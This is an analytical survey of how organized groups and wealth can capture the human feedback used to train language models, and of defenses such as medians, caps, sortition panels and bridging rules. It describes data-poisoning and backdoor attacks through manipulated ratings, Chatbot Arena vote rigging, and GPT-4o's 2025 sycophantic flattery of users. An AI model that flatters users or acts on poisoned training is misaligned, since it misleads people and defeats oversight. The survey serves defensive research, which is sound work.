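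The easiest way to gain influence depends on how the developer sets the weights. If every account counts equally, a group can run many accounts. If every comparison counts equally, it can rate more responses than others. If stake sets the weights, it can buy tokens or borrow them, as the vote sellers on Steemit did. Under any of these rules, a group may also gain by exaggerating its preferences or influencing which prompts and responses raters see.

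### Why lying can pay

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examine whether raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. They assume that each rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of a response's features. The methods they test estimate each rater's weights separately, then use all the estimates to choose outputs.

In one example, there are two raters and two features, say detail and warmth. The first rater cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. Response A has 0.5 units of each, while response B has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. The method picks the response that gives the raters the higher total satisfaction.

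| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater's true satisfaction | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second rater's true satisfaction | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| First rater's satisfaction when pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the lie | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first rater changes the result from A to B by choosing between responses as if warmth were a flaw. The first rater gains 0.25 units and the second loses 0.5. Maximizing the satisfaction of the worst-off rater does not prevent this, because a rater can pretend to be the worst off.

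Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the damage can be far greater than this, with one dishonest rater destroying almost all of the possible satisfaction in the worst case. Suppose ten raters care about a single feature, and each gets one unit of satisfaction per unit of it. Response A has 0.99 units, so their total satisfaction is 9.9. Response B gives them nothing and gives an eleventh rater 0.1, but it also has 0.995 units of a feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh rater claims to value that feature at 10 per unit, B's reported total is at least 9.95. B then wins, and true satisfaction falls from 9.9 to 0.1.

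This example works only because the method lets the eleventh rater claim a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's. A developer could prevent this exaggeration by scaling every rater's preferences to the same overall strength, but this would also erase real differences in how much people care. Ordinary preference training leaves less room for exaggeration because it uses little information about how strongly raters feel.

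Any training method that removes raters' incentive to lie can leave them far less satisfied in total than the best possible outcome would. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in voting theory shows that if a voting rule can pick any of three or more options, it can be strategyproof, meaning that no voter ever gains by lying, only if one voter always decides. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this to prove that a strategyproof training method with k raters may achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction, or 1% with 100 raters. This would happen if the rater who decides loves a response that is useless to the other 99, who would all have been happy with another one.

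### The median rule and its price

To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption about the features and replace the average with a median. Their method estimates how much each rater values each feature, then takes the middle value for each feature separately. Suppose five raters value warmth at −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5. Both the average and the median are 1. If the fifth rater claims a value of 50, the average rises to 10 but the median stays at 1. They could move the median only by reporting a value below 1, which would make the model colder.

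Comparisons give only estimates of these values, so the method considers every plausible set of medians and picks the outputs that do best under the least favorable one. Estimation errors leave raters some incentive to lie, but the bound on what they can gain by lying halves when each rater makes four times as many comparisons.

The price is a loss of satisfaction compared with the best possible outputs. Leaving out logarithms, the proven limit on this loss is:

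loss ≤ constant × √(d / k) + constant × c × k × √(d / n)

Here d is the number of features, k is the number of raters, n is the number of comparisons each rater makes, and c measures how poorly those comparisons cover the best outputs. The first term reflects the difference between the median and the average and shrinks as more raters join, but the second term grows. If the number of raters doubles, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same, so the developer needs eight times as many in total. The formula gives an upper limit on the loss, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

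The additional assumption is that a model can vary every feature independently. This rules out the detail and warmth example, where the only response with more detail had no warmth. Real features often conflict this way. For example, a more cautious answer tends to be longer and less direct.

A median also ignores how strongly people feel. If 60 raters value a feature at −1 and 40 value it at 3, the average is 0.6 but the median is −1, so the model avoids something that would raise total satisfaction. Adding more raters with the same split would not help. The proof that the method approaches the best outputs relies on the median approaching the average as the group grows, which does not happen with ratings this lopsided.

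A strategyproof rule also doesn't prevent capture by people who tell the truth. Somebody who runs six of eleven accounts sets every median by reporting their real preferences from each account. A majority of stake gives the same power over a stake-weighted median, such as the one Bittensor uses. An and Du list robustness to strategic manipulation as an open problem in this field. They also warn that systems trained to discourage lying can appear to succeed because the simulated liars used to test them were too weak.

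### Steering a model through thumbs-up ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues tested whether an ordinary user could change a model using only prompts and ratings. The simulated user prompted the model so that it sometimes produced an unwanted statement, then gave that statement a thumbs-up. The researchers mixed these ratings with ordinary ones and trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open-weight language model, on the mix. They mainly used KTO, which learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of comparisons, and cross-checked the results on a second model of similar size.

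| Unwanted behavior | Type of test | Manipulated ratings | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying that an invented animal exists | Multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 51% to 65% |
| Repeating false financial news | Multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | 81% |
| Repeating false financial news | Multiple choice | 100, plus 10,000 ordinary ratings | 73% |
| Writing insecure code | Open-ended | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
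| Making false claims | Open-ended | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false answer about the animal 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time. Its score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed after the attack, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed it.

The false beliefs were much weaker than they appeared in the multiple-choice tests. When the researchers asked open questions about the animal or the news, the model reverted to its original answers after training on datasets of up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40% of the ratings were manipulated. Insecure code was easier to induce, probably because the model could already write it and only had to become more likely to do so. The attack also worked less well with DPO, with an effect of 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call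 this comparable to the KTO results, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the training method matters a great deal.

They also conclude that success depends mainly on the number of manipulated ratings, not on their share of the data. Theoretical results seem to conflict with this. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) explain in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that earlier work proved an attacker who adds comparisons must add a number proportional to the size of the original dataset. They also prove, for a simplified kind of model, that an attacker must reverse more existing labels when the honest data conflict more strongly with the attacker's goal.

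An attacker can supply a small share of all ratings and still dominate one subject if the honest ratings concern other subjects. In the test with 10,000 ordinary ratings, the attacker supplied only about 1% of the data but probably almost all of the ratings about the false news. Ratings of recipes or homework help would do little to counteract those. If 900 honest users had rated the same question, the attacker's 100 ratings would have been a small minority. A small group is therefore most dangerous on subjects that few other people rate.

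Experiments with hidden triggers fit this explanation. *SAFER* (2025) cites a study in which 0.5% of the comparisons were enough to plant a backdoor, a harmful behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular signal. Honest raters never see the signal, so their ratings don't discourage the behavior. *SAFER* also cites an attack that reversed only 0.3% of the labels. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a dishonest rater who made a model's answers noticeably longer without much effect on other behavior. Many of these attacks require someone who can write or edit the training data, so they are better evidence about a corrupt contractor than about a crowd of users.

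### Rigging votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the votes. Its method of collecting and pooling comparisons is close to the first half of preference training, though a leaderboard does not train a model. Its data are public.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes. The simulated attacker recognized models by their writing with 95% accuracy and voted whenever the target model appeared. Moving a model in the top five up one place took between 322 and 1,236 votes. Moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes, about 7% of the votes it already had. The attacker also had to make 206,000 requests, because the target rarely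 came up.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that an attacker can raise a target model's rank by voting in battles where it doesn't appear. In a Bradley–Terry fit, a win counts for more when the loser's score is higher, so votes that raise one model also raise the models that have beaten it. In their simulations, 20,000 rigged votes, little more than 1% of the total, lifted the target about four places on average if the attacker voted only when it appeared, and about ten places if the attacker voted in every battle. Voting in every battle gained the target five or six places even if it never appeared, and 100,000 additional honest votes reduced the gain by only about one place.

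These results also apply to reward models. But a change in rank can overstate the change in score. Models in the middle of a long leaderboard often have nearly equal scores, so a small increase can move one past several others.

Defenses worked best against careless attackers. Min and colleagues could remove 80% of the gain from one simple strategy by suspending accounts that gave the same response too many times in a row. A statistical test for unusual voting caught more sophisticated attackers, but when they made about 20% of their votes look normal, detection fell to 20% and they kept more than 85% of their gain. At its strictest setting, a filter that discarded votes contradicting the models' past records reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven.

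Raising the attacker's costs looks more promising. Without defenses, the main expense was about $440 to build the tool that recognizes the target model. If the site accepted each prompt only once, every request would cost the attacker about $2.20, and moving the fifth-placed model to first would cost over $450,000. Logins and limits on votes per account would raise the cost further. These measures would do less to stop a company from promoting its own model, because it can recognize that model's answers from its records. A rich attacker could also hire real people to vote.

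Chatbot Arena's operators worked with the researchers on these defenses. They said in January 2025 that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the real leaderboard.

### Defenses during training

Developers can also try to make training less sensitive to bad labels. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Yang, Xu and Lai calculate how much reversing each comparison could change the model. They then remove or give less weight to the comparisons with the largest possible effect, without trying to identify which ones an attacker reversed.

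They tested this defense on 160,000 comparisons, 30% of them reversed, and measured how far the trained model was from one trained on clean data. When the attacker had reversed the most influential comparisons, removing them cut this distance from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attacker chose reversals to reach a particular goal, a penalty on large changes left a distance of 0.130, and adding removal reduced it only to 0.118. At lower levels of attack, the defense sometimes did more harm than the attack because it also discarded good data. The main experiments used a much simpler model than a chatbot.

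Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, look for labels that do not fit the rest of the data. They prove that existing training methods do not guarantee that a severely wrong label loses its influence, and they propose a version of DPO that does. Removing the labels it flagged in Anthropic's public dataset improved the results of several training methods.

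A method that looks for answers that do not fit the rest can find comparisons that raters marked backwards by mistake. It is harder to justify on questions of value, because a sincere minority's answers also stand out. If captured raters supply most of the data, the honest raters become the outliers. The same objection applies to tests for unusual voting.

Some training avoids this kind of capture by not using ratings. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a method in which a fixed rule scores the model's answers, for example by checking a calculation, so there are no outside preference labels for an attacker to corrupt. The paper notes an exception for decentralized training, where untrusted computers generate the answers. A fixed rule also can't judge tone or political balance, where capture would be hardest to detect.

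### A shift without an organized group

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

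This did not require anyone to organize or lie, because users can honestly like an agreeable answer and OpenAI had given their ratings more influence over the model. The ratings were probably not the only cause, since the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment.

OpenAI's checks did not stop the update. The company had tried it on a small group of users, whose thumbs-up ratings and other responses were favorable. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Behavior that was rewarded in training is likely to score well on a test that relies on the same kind of feedback, so an organized group that supplied many of the ratings could influence both the training and the test.

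There appears to be no publicly documented case of an organized group capturing the preference training of a deployed language model. Token voting has real cases, such as the takeover of Steem and the ruling on the Ukraine minerals deal, but the evidence on AI feedback comes from simulations and small models. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that capture has not happened, because companies publish little about their feedback data and a successful group's feedback would look like popular opinion.

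### What control costs and what it could earn

Under Liu and colleagues' rule for token votes, the stake needed to control a vote should be worth at least as much as a group could gain from a false ruling. Where stake sets the weight of AI feedback, a group can buy control at the market price of stake, although a large purchase would raise that price. If people choose what to rate, the group may need much less than half of all stake, because it only has to outweigh the others who rate the subject it cares about.

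The possible gain is much harder to bound. A bet pays a fixed amount, but influence over a model can keep producing gains as long as people use the model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. If a company could steer such a model toward its products and earn one extra cent per user per week, it would gain $260 million a year. A political group might value its influence without expecting any income from it. Without a maximum gain, a designer can't calculate how much stake would be enough.

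Ordinary feedback requires no stake, so a group seeking control only has to put in the work of producing ratings. One hundred ratings were enough to change a small model's multiple-choice answers on a narrow subject, and at a minute each they would take less than two hours. Nobody has shown that this would work on a large commercial model with filters.

Slashing, which takes part of a voter's stake as a penalty, can deter manipulation if somebody later establishes that the vote was wrong. A reviewer can do this for some of the claims in the experiments, such as whether the stock market fell or whether a piece of code is insecure. But *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference questions typically have no true label. Penalizing disagreement with the majority, as UMA does, would only reward a group that had captured the majority.

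The trained model's later performance is a poor basis for judging any single rating, because it reflects thousands of people's ratings at once and can be measured only long after each was given. OpenAI decided within days that its update had been a mistake, but that decision concerned the whole model and gave no grounds for penalizing a user who had sincerely clicked thumbs-up on a flattering answer.

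## Ways to limit the influence of wealth on pooled feedback

Penalties cannot deter dishonest votes on questions without a correct answer, so limiting the influence of wealth on those questions requires changing how votes are weighted or combined. The mildest changes still weight votes by stake but give large holders fewer votes per token. Others base the weights on a person's identity, accuracy or background instead, or require support from people who usually disagree with each other.

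### Caps and square-root votes

A cap, such as the one Lui and Sun proposed for Bittensor, limits how many of an account's tokens count. Square-root voting gives an account with w tokens √w votes, so an account with 100 times as many tokens as another gets only ten times as many votes.

The idea comes from quadratic voting, in which people pay V² credits for V votes. Each extra vote costs more than the last, so people buy many votes only on questions they care about a lot. Bennett and colleagues point out that the economic argument for this system assumes each person has only one account. Tokens also differ from credits that an organizer hands out equally, because rich voters start with more tokens.

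Motepalli and Jacobsen (2023), in *How Does Stake Distribution Influence Consensus?*, calculated the effect of square-root weights on ten blockchains where validators approve transactions by stake-weighted vote. Inequality among validators, measured by the Gini coefficient, would fall by 37% on average, and the number of validators needed to block transactions on Polygon would rise from four to nine. But the calculation assumes that nobody would split their stake among several validators to gain weight. They acknowledge that making such splitting expensive enough remains an open problem. On Ethereum, where anyone could run a validator with 32 tokens, a single service controlled about a third of the more than 800,000 validators.

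Suppose somebody has 10,000 tokens and divides them equally among several accounts:

| Accounts | Tokens in each | Votes from each | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |

If an account's votes equal the square root of its tokens, a holder who splits tokens evenly across n accounts gets √n times as many votes. Someone who splits 10,000 tokens across 10,000 accounts is back to one vote per token, and accounts with less than one token each would produce more votes than tokens.

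Fees for opening and using accounts reduce this gain but do not remove it. If each account costs c tokens in fees and holds x tokens, it casts √x votes at a total cost of x + c. The holder therefore wants to maximize:

votes per token spent = √x / (x + c)

This is highest when x = c, so a holder who spends a tokens gets:

total votes = a / (2√c)

If each account's votes equal the square root of its tokens and opening an account costs one token, someone with 10,000 tokens can open 5,000 accounts, keep one token in each, and cast 5,000 votes. Doubling the fee lowers the total to about 3,500, still 35 times what a single account would give. Splitting tokens this way also makes total votes rise in direct proportion to tokens, which the square root was supposed to prevent.

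Bennett and colleagues prove that no voting rule based only on account balances can stop wealthy people from using multiple accounts to collect more votes than people with fewer tokens. If an account with m tokens gets any votes, someone with a tokens can open about a / m such accounts and collect those votes from each one. Caps on votes per account fail in the same way.

Bennett and colleagues replayed the ten most recent completed proposals in each of five large DAOs to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to match all the votes cast. On Uniswap, the average was $302.6 million with one token, one vote, but only about $75,000 with square-root voting if the attacker split the tokens across many accounts. The same $75,000 in a single account would have bought 0.38% of the votes needed. Across the five DAOs, square-root voting made the attack 1,172 to 4,039 times cheaper. Replacing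 the square root with a fourth root, which favors small accounts even more, lowered the cost on Uniswap to $1,300.

These figures assume that only the attacker splits their tokens, but other large holders would have the same reason to do so. If everyone split theirs optimally, votes would again be proportional to tokens, and an attack on Uniswap would again cost about $300 million. Square-root voting without identity checks therefore either exposes honest voters to a cheap attack or has almost no effect.

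Waiting periods do little against a patient attacker, who can fund multiple accounts months in advance. Refundable deposits tie up the attacker's money without costing them much. A fee that rose with each additional account could work, but only if someone could tell which accounts belonged to the same person.

Bennett and colleagues suggest combining rules instead, for example by requiring a proposal to pass both a square-root vote and an ordinary token vote. An attacker who won the first vote cheaply would still need a majority of tokens to win the second. This protects a treasury, but large holders can still block anything they dislike. Combining votes also fits preference training poorly, because a model has to respond even when the two votes disagree.

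### Knowing who is a person

A rule that assigns votes based only on account balances cannot both limit the influence of wealth and remove the incentive to split accounts. Limiting the influence of wealth requires giving large accounts fewer votes per token than small ones, but then the owner of a large account can gain votes by dividing the tokens among several smaller accounts.

Kwon, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains*, prove a related result about the power to approve transactions. In their model, if people start with very unequal resources, power is very unlikely to become nearly equal unless one person pays more to run ten accounts than ten people would pay to run one each. A flat fee of $10 per account does not meet this condition, because the total is $100 either way. On Bitcoin, a participant at the 15th percentile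 had less than 0.0015% of the richest participant's computing power. Kwon and colleagues knew of no way to impose the extra cost without a trusted party.

Weighting feedback by stake avoids the need to check identities, but it gives wealthier people more influence. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020), a review of ways to establish that an account belongs to a unique person, argues that blockchain communities became plutocracies because they lacked such a method. Counting people equally requires checking that no one is counted twice. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) describes several possible checks, including the European Union's digital identity wallet, introductions by members who have already passed the check, and attending an event in person.

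Identity checks that scan people's bodies or documents reduce their privacy, and some people cannot or will not enroll. People can also sell their credentials. If a verified identity cost $20, an attacker could buy 10,000 of them for $200,000, and money would again buy influence. An identity check therefore protects a vote only if buying enough identities to control it would cost more than control is worth.

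A company that hires its raters has a much easier task, because a rater it has identified cannot easily return under another name. Identity checks also make square-root voting work as intended, although someone with 10,000 tokens would still have 100 times as many votes as someone with one. A developer who wants everyone to count equally might as well ignore the tokens.

### Weighting by measured accuracy

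If a developer weights raters by their accuracy on questions with known answers, raters can't buy weight directly. A rich person could still hire experts to answer these questions, but this would do little harm if the experts also answered the other questions honestly.

Accuracy weights need identity checks too. The formula for the best weights on yes/no questions gives a weight of 1.39 to someone who is right 80% of the time and 4.60 to someone who is right 99% of the time. If the less accurate person ran five accounts that all gave the same answers, they would have a combined weight of 6.93 and outvote the more accurate person, because the formula treats each account's answers as independent.

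An organized group can also answer the test questions correctly and lie only on the subject it wants to influence. Mixing hidden tests into ordinary work makes this harder, but only if the tests cover that subject. A good record on arithmetic questions is weak evidence that someone will be honest about a product they sell.

The method has no sound basis for questions of preference, because they have no known answers. Scoring raters by how often they agree with the majority would take weight away from everyone with unusual tastes.

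### Panels chosen by lottery

Sortition selects people by lottery, as many countries do for juries. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* applies it to training data. Sana and colleagues start with 1,394 people who rated chatbot responses for PRISM and try to make their combined influence reflect the US adult population.

The panel had quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. For most categories, the share of the panel had to fall within 10% of the population share, so a group that made up 20% of adults needed between 18% and 22% of the seats. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members. Many panels could meet them, so an algorithm sets the odds of drawing each one. It makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Two people with the same seven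 traits always have the same chance.

Sana and colleagues use this lottery in two ways. The first draws one panel, trains only on its members' comparisons and gives each member a weight of 1/145. The second keeps everybody's comparisons and sets each person's weight by their chance of selection, π_i:

loss = the sum, over all raters, of (π_i / 145) × (average loss on rater i's comparisons)

The selection chances add up to 145, so the weights add up to one. If someone with traits that are rare in the pool has a 50% chance of selection and someone with common traits has a 5% chance, the first person's preferences count ten times as much. The loss for a single panel, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, equals this weighted loss.

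To compare the methods, Sana and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, using DPO with β = 0.1. They judged the models against 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had written and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times. The table shows how many of the other four models each 8-billion-parameter model beat on average.

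| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Other models beaten, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quota panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Everyone, weighted by chance of selection | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, with each comparison counting equally | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | none | none | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the quota panel's model beat the model trained on everyone equally 61.8% of the time, while the reweighted model did so only 52.0% of the time. The five models ranked in the same order at all three sizes, and the gap between the reweighted and unweighted models grew from 0.038 to 0.076 as the models got larger.

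The small gain from reweighting is the more informative result, because both models learned from the same people. But reweighting also stops prolific raters from counting more than others, so this comparison still mixes two changes. The quota panel's larger advantage is harder to attribute to representativeness. If representativeness were the cause, the reweighted model should have shared much more of that advantage, because its weights come from the same lottery.

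Repetition may explain part of the difference. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's model trained on each of its comparisons about 20 times on average, while the full pool's model trained on each one twice. When Sana and colleagues shortened training so that the models had changed by similar amounts, the order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly. But they trained on only one panel, and none of the five models was trained on feedback from 145 people chosen without quotas. Comparing several panels of each kind would show how much the quotas contribute.

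The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. PRISM recorded only 56 of the 145 members in the United States and 27 in the United Kingdom. None of the quotas covered income or wealth. Education and employment are related to both, but a panel could meet every quota and still contain too few poor people. Adding an income quota would be simple if raters reported their incomes honestly.

A small panel also has sampling error. If the population is evenly split between two responses, a panel of 145 will often split 54% to 46% by chance. With β = 0.1 and an undecided starting model, training on that panel could produce a model that gives the favored response about 83% of the time.

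Sortition gives an organized minority fewer ways to gain influence than most other rules do. Its members cannot gain weight by rating more responses or buying tokens, and they cannot be sure of selection. They could still join the pool in large numbers, and quotas for age or religion would not stop the panel from filling with people who share one opinion. Without checks on identity and background, they could also open many accounts and claim rare traits, which the lottery favors.

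### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate the notes, and the site shows those with broad support. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that a note originally needed about 84% of its raters to call it helpful. In February 2022, the site replaced this rule with one based on agreement between people who usually disagree.

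The new rule gives a rating of 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It then fits this formula to all the ratings:

predicted rating = constant + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, so it does not need data on anyone's politics. The last term accounts for support that a note gets because it suits one side. The remaining support is the note's helpfulness, which must reach about 0.4 for the note to appear.

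Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and ten have a viewpoint of −1. The constant is 0.17, close to the real system's value, and no rater is unusually lenient. All 90 call the first note helpful and all ten call it unhelpful. A helpfulness of 0.33 and a slant of 0.5 fit these ratings exactly, so the note stays hidden despite 90% approval. For the second note, 75% of each side call it helpful, which gives a helpfulness of 0.58 and a slant of zero. This note appears, although the old rule would have hidden it.

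This simplified example leaves out the penalties that keep the fitted numbers small. In it, the first note would score no better if the larger side had 9,000 accounts, so adding paid or fake supporters to one side achieves little. *Aggregation* says that the rule's results differ most from simple averages for notes with a strong slant. A developer could score chatbot responses the same way, but several people would have to rate each response, and most feedback datasets have only one rater per comparison.

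The evidence that the rule improves results is mixed. Bertani and colleagues found that raters were less clearly divided into two opposing groups after the change, but the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Ten outside evaluators rated the later notes more helpful on average, but with only 160 notes the difference could easily be chance. The rule also settled fewer notes than the old one. Other changes to the site at the time may have affected the results.

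Requiring broad support leaves most notes hidden. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) studied 437,396 notes and found that only 10% ever appeared, and 30.2% of those later disappeared. Once a note was visible, people whose past ratings differed from its author's tended to rate it more negatively, whether because they sincerely disagreed or because they wanted it removed.

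Prolific raters still have a lot of influence. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found that about 20% of raters supplied 80% of the ratings, and that the most active raters were also the most politically polarized. When they removed the ten most active people from a pool of about 1.3 million and reran the algorithm, 4,587 of the 152,565 visible notes (3%) disappeared. That is a large effect for so few raters, though it does not mean they were wrong.

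An organized minority can use the Community Notes rule to block notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the real algorithm on simulated ratings. When 20% of raters voted against every helpful note with a particular slant, none of those notes appeared, while notes with the opposite slant were almost unaffected. When the honest raters were polarized or chose which notes to rate by slant, as few as 5% could block nearly all the notes they targeted.

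X tries to exclude bad raters by dropping people whose ratings match the final results less than two thirds of the time. This is accuracy weighting without known answers. It failed in the simulations when about 12% of raters always voted against helpful notes, because those raters had changed the results enough to look accurate themselves. Real raters may behave differently from simulated ones. X also requires raters to have a verified phone number and an account at least six months old, which makes fake accounts harder to add.

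Blocking would work differently for a chatbot, because the model cannot leave the reply blank. If no response won support from both sides, the developer would have to choose a default, and a group that preferred the default would have a reason to block everything else.

The rule may also miss divisions based on wealth, because it represents each person's viewpoint with a single number that mostly captures the main disagreement among raters. If that disagreement is between left and right, a response that pleases rich people on both sides will appear to have broad support, even if poorer people on both sides dislike it. The rule protects poor raters from rich ones only if enough poor people take part and their ratings differ from those of rich people in a way the number can capture.

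### Protecting the worst-off group

Another approach divides raters into groups and chooses the result that makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. Suppose response A gives each of 90 people a satisfaction of 0.9 and each of ten others 0.1, while response B gives each of the 90 people 0.6 and each of the ten 0.5. A has the higher average when everyone counts equally, 0.82 against 0.59. This approach would still choose B, because its lowest group average is 0.5 instead of 0.1. In the college-admissions assistant example, the approach would protect the students who need to hear about the Pell Grant, provided the developer had grouped users by income.

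*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods for protecting groups generally need explicit knowledge of who belongs to which group, and developers often don't have it. Whoever draws the groups also has a lot of power, because a labeled group of ten people gets as much protection as a labeled group of a million, and people without a label get none.

The rule gives groups a strong reason to exaggerate. Suppose a third response, C, gives the 90 people a satisfaction of 0.2 and the other ten 0.9. If the ten claim to get nothing from A or B, the lowest reported satisfaction is 0 for A and B and 0.2 for C, so C wins. The median rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues prevents some exaggeration of this kind, but it does not give small groups special protection.

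Kim and colleagues propose a rule that needs no labels and makes a response's share of the outputs roughly match the share of people who like it best. It scores each response by its lowest win rate against any other response, then sets output shares in proportion to these scores. In the three-color example, blue's lowest win rate is 60%, red's is 40% against blue, and green's is 0% against red. The model would produce blue 60% of the time and red 40%, as random dictatorship would. Standard training made red about 95% of outputs. With more complicated preferences, the match is only approximate because comparisons alone do not reveal everyone's first choice.

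The rule also limits what a group can gain by lying. A group with a share s of the total weight can never raise its favorite response above (1 + s) / 2 of the outputs. This guarantee is weak, since the limit is 55% for a group with only 10% of the weight. But when Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, lying raised the share of a group's favorite by an average of less than 0.1 percentage points under one version of the rule, compared with 6.1 points under standard training.

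The results for a small language model were weaker. In one test, the least represented group received 14% of its proportional share of the outputs, compared with 13% under DPO. In another, it received 50%, compared with 38%.

Making outputs proportional to the weights removes the extra advantage that standard training gives a majority, but it does not reduce a rich person's weight. If stake sets the weights, about 60% of the outputs will still match the preferences of someone with 60% of the stake.

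### Choosing a rule for the question

The best rule for pooling feedback depends on what raters are judging. On questions of fact, giving more weight to more accurate raters can be justified. When most people share a preference, such as for clear instructions, their ratings differ mainly through carelessness, so almost any large pool of honest raters will do. On a contested value, such as how a model should discuss abortion, the choice of rule can determine which side's view the model learns.

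A developer could use accuracy weights for medical facts and a quota panel for political tone, but many responses involve both. For example, whether a reply about a vaccine should mention a very rare side effect depends on the facts about the risk and on how much caution people want. Raters could judge the two separately, so that an expert's extra weight on the facts would not give them more influence over the tone.

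The table compares the rules. "Identity check" means making sure that each person has only one account.

| Rule | Best suited to | Information required | Resistance to split identities | Resistance to wealth | What an organized minority can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap or square root of stake | Facts, if stake predicts accuracy | Account balances | None without an identity check | None without an identity check, partial with one | Split its tokens among many accounts |
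| One person, one vote | Shared preferences | Identity check | As strong as the check | High, unless people sell their identities | Dominate subjects that few others rate |
| Measured accuracy | Facts | Questions with known answers, identity check | Low without the check | High, though money can buy expert help | Pass the tests, then lie about its own subject |
| Quota panel | Shared preferences and contested values | Identity check, each rater's background | As strong as the check | High, but needs an income quota to represent poorer people | Join the pool in large numbers or claim rare traits |
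| Agreement across groups | Contested values | Many ratings of the same responses | Moderate, since extra accounts on one side add little | Moderate, but can miss divisions by wealth | Block responses that others support |
| Worst-off group | Contested values | Each rater's group and satisfaction | Moderate, if nobody can invent a group | High only if the groups reflect income | Exaggerate its dissatisfaction |
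| Proportional outputs | Contested values | Comparisons among all the responses | Same as the weights it uses | Prevents a majority of stake from taking nearly everything | Gain a limited amount by lying |
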